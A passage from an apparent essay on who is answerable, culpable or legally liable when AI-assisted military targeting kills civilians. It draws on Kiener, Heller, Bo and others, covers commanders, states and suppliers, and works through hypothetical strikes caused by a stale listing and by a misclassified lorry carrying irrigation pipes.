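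Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when we fail to do it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but couldn't has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the accident, so the next best thing is to acknowledge his part in it, describe the care he took, and assure the parents that he did not disregard their child's life. Dismissing the death as bad luck would insult the parents.

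This differs from strict liability in law, under which someone may have to pay or face punishment for an act whatever their state of mind. The driver owes an answer in any case, but he can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

Other philosophers disagree with Kiener. David Shoemaker thinks that we are answerable only for what reflects our judgement, and a blameless accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener concedes that he has no conclusive argument, and offers his view as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver afterwards. The disagreement is partly about the word "answerable", since someone who sides with Shoemaker could still think that the driver should go and see the parents. But Kiener adds that the parents are entitled to demand the visit, which is an important difference for a bereaved family.

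When software is involved, many people resemble the driver. For a self-driving vehicle, Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. For a targeting system, the list would also include the intelligence office, the commander and the officer who approved the strike. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

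This is a serious difficulty, because when too many people are responsible, it can seem as if nobody is. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this already happens without AI. The person who estimates civilian deaths feels that the commander forced an unrealistic figure, while the commander relied on information that seemed good. Everyone can then believe that somebody else was at fault. The farmer's widow might receive forty honest answers, none of which explains the death. Kiener's theory needs an institution to support it, such as an investigator who collects the answers and an official who has to give the family the result in person.

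Kiener also insists that answering doesn't require a sophisticated account of what happened, but explanation tools would still be needed to check whether the answer is true. The driver can say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but the parents have reason to believe him only because someone can examine the brakes and the skid marks. If an officer says that the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, somebody has to rerun the software before the family can know whether that is true.

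### What a court would have to prove

A court could convict few of these people of a war crime. Bo explains that war crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities, such as attacking civilians, currently require direct intent. The officer intended to destroy a rocket launcher. The head of the intelligence office may have been reckless, but he did not intend to kill a farmer.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, does not think gaps in accountability are unique to AI. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the gap should worry us only if autonomous weapons widen it, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

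Bo accepts that the gap exists but does not think it is inevitable. She thinks it persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm, partly because governments lack the will to pursue the rest, and partly because people assume some mistakes are unavoidable. She also thinks Heller compares the wrong things, because most armed forces plan to combine people with AI and the errors come from both. The officer's mistake about the lorry followed from an out-of-date listing and a screen that showed no date, and it makes little sense to call it either a human or a machine error. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no human benchmark for judging the machines.

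Heller is right about honest, isolated mistakes, since no explanation will turn a sincere belief into criminal intent. Bo is more persuasive about mistakes that recur for the same reason. The missing statistics weaken both arguments, because without them nobody can show that AI has widened the gap either.

Bo expects criminal law to change. Courts may focus more on whether people knew about a risk and whether they failed to supervise or stop a system. The outcome would then depend on which risks the developer and user could foresee and understand. The UN mission's finding on Minab, which referred to awareness of a substantial risk, is already closer to this kind of test than to one of direct intent. Bo's view is a prediction, since no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system when Bo wrote.

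If the law moves this way, explanations will matter much more as evidence. Once a developer's report shows that a classifier relies on sand, anyone who uses it in a district of sandy tracks can't claim ignorance. This could also give armies a motive not to ask for the report. Devitt's exception for people who keep themselves uninformed covers this morally, but the law would need an equivalent, such as a duty to examine a system before using it. Bo also warns that with some opaque systems a court might be unable to establish causation at all.

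#### Commanders

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates that they knew about or had reason to know about. West argues that this doctrine, together with state responsibility, is enough to maintain accountability for military AI. In her view, the important task is to give commanders the predictability, training and discipline they need before they rely on a system for which they are legally liable.

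The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons awkwardly. Bo notes that many people regard it as a cure-all, and cites an article by Alessandra Spadaro whose title begins *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A weapon cannot commit a crime for the commander to punish. Decision-support systems have human users, but if the officer who approved the strike had no criminal intent, there is no subordinate's crime either. Commanders remain liable for their own decisions, so a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that can't distinguish farmers from fighters may be guilty even if no one else committed a crime. Commanders who were careless about software they didn't understand fall between these cases, and West's requirements would do most to reduce their number. If an army has trained its commanders and given them the test results, they have far less excuse for such carelessness.

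#### States

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. It must make reparation if its armed forces breach humanitarian law, whether or not a court convicts anyone. In the farmer's case, the lapsed reviews and the missing date are strong evidence that the army did not do everything feasible to verify its targets. To hold the state responsible, the widow wouldn't have to show which of forty people was at fault.

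In practice, this may not help her much. Claims between states usually belong to governments, and her own government may have other priorities. State responsibility also requires a breach. If the army did everything feasible and killed the farmer anyway, the strike may have been lawful. Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap".

#### Suppliers

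Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict binds the state but does not oblige companies to make products that comply with it. Giving a task to a machine doesn't transfer the legal duty to comply. A system that labels a vehicle a launcher makes a factual determination, and one that labels it a lawful target makes a legal determination. The people who use the system have to ensure that both are right. An army therefore can't defend the farmer's death to his government by blaming the software company.

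This leaves companies free to build systems that the state may not lawfully be able to use. Sari and Evans criticise the British defence ministry, whose directive on AI has a section on ethics and law with almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. They want the ministry to start early on working out what its legal obligations require and turning them into detailed requirements for suppliers. A contract could, for example, require every screen to show the date of the intelligence behind a recommendation. A supplier that left out the date would be liable to the army for breach of contract, but the army would remain responsible for the strike.

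Companies also have moral responsibilities that don't depend on contracts. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that even civilian developers bear some responsibility for military uses of their products, because such uses are reasonably foreseeable, but that they might meet this responsibility by taking steps to make these uses less likely. The argument seems at least as strong for a company that sells targeting software. If the company could foresee that users would expect the software to catch outdated entries, it should have told them plainly that the software did not.

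### A fully explained mistake with nobody at fault

In a different hypothetical strike, the army has done everything well. The classifier's trials covered this district and this season, and 6% of its nominations were wrong, both in the trials and in service. The listing is a month old, the threshold is set where the trials supported it, and the screen shows everything. An analyst spends ten minutes on a lorry that scored 0.86 and sends a second drone for another look. She approves the strike, and it kills a man who was carrying irrigation pipes on a rack.

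The explanation is complete and accurate. Engineers find that hiding the pipes lowers the score to 0.31, because the pipes look like launch rails from above at dusk. Of the 20 other officers who see the file, 17 approve the attack. Nobody was reckless or negligent, so nobody is to blame and there is no crime.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes a culpability gap, where there is nobody to blame or hold legally liable, from an accountability gap, where people cannot trace and explain what happened. The explanation has not failed, because it closes the accountability gap even though the culpability gap remains. Without it, the army could also have blamed bad luck for the death of the farmer killed because of a stale listing, and his widow could not have known whether that was true.

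However, someone did choose to accept the 6% rate, which implies about 30 mistakes in 500 nominations. An official who approves that rate doesn't know who will die but can be confident that somebody will, unless later checks catch every mistake. In Crawford's terms, these are deaths that armed forces foresee and accept, not genuine accidents. The official has to be able to justify the rate, and might do so by showing that analysts working without the software would have found the same launchers but made 45 mistakes instead of 30, and that no better system was available.

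That is a good justification for the policy, but it may not satisfy the dead man's family. The software probably makes different mistakes from the analysts, so he might have survived under the old method. The official can truthfully tell the family that the software saved other people, whom nobody can identify. On Kiener's view, the official still has to face them and give that answer, and so do the analyst and the commander, even though each has an adequate excuse.

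Some philosophers would go further and ask someone to take on responsibility without fault. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for harm because of their moral entanglement with what caused it. This fits a decent engineer who feels partly responsible for the death even though she tested everything. Punishing her would be unfair, and a punishment that everyone knew was undeserved would be a poor way to respect the victim's family.

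A state can make amends for a mistaken killing even if nobody was at fault. It chose to use a system that would kill some people by mistake, and it gained the military advantage, so it seems fair that it should pay when this happens. It could commit in advance to paying for every civilian death, lawful or not, and to telling the family what the investigation found. This would settle compensation without a long dispute about fault, but a government that pays automatically may feel less need to investigate, and without an investigation nobody learns what caused the mistake.

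Once the army knows about the pipes, it has to tell its analysts, add pictures of pipe racks to the training data, or keep the system away from farms at dusk. If it does none of these things and a second driver dies the same way a month later, his family will be able to blame the army, even if the error rate is still 6%.
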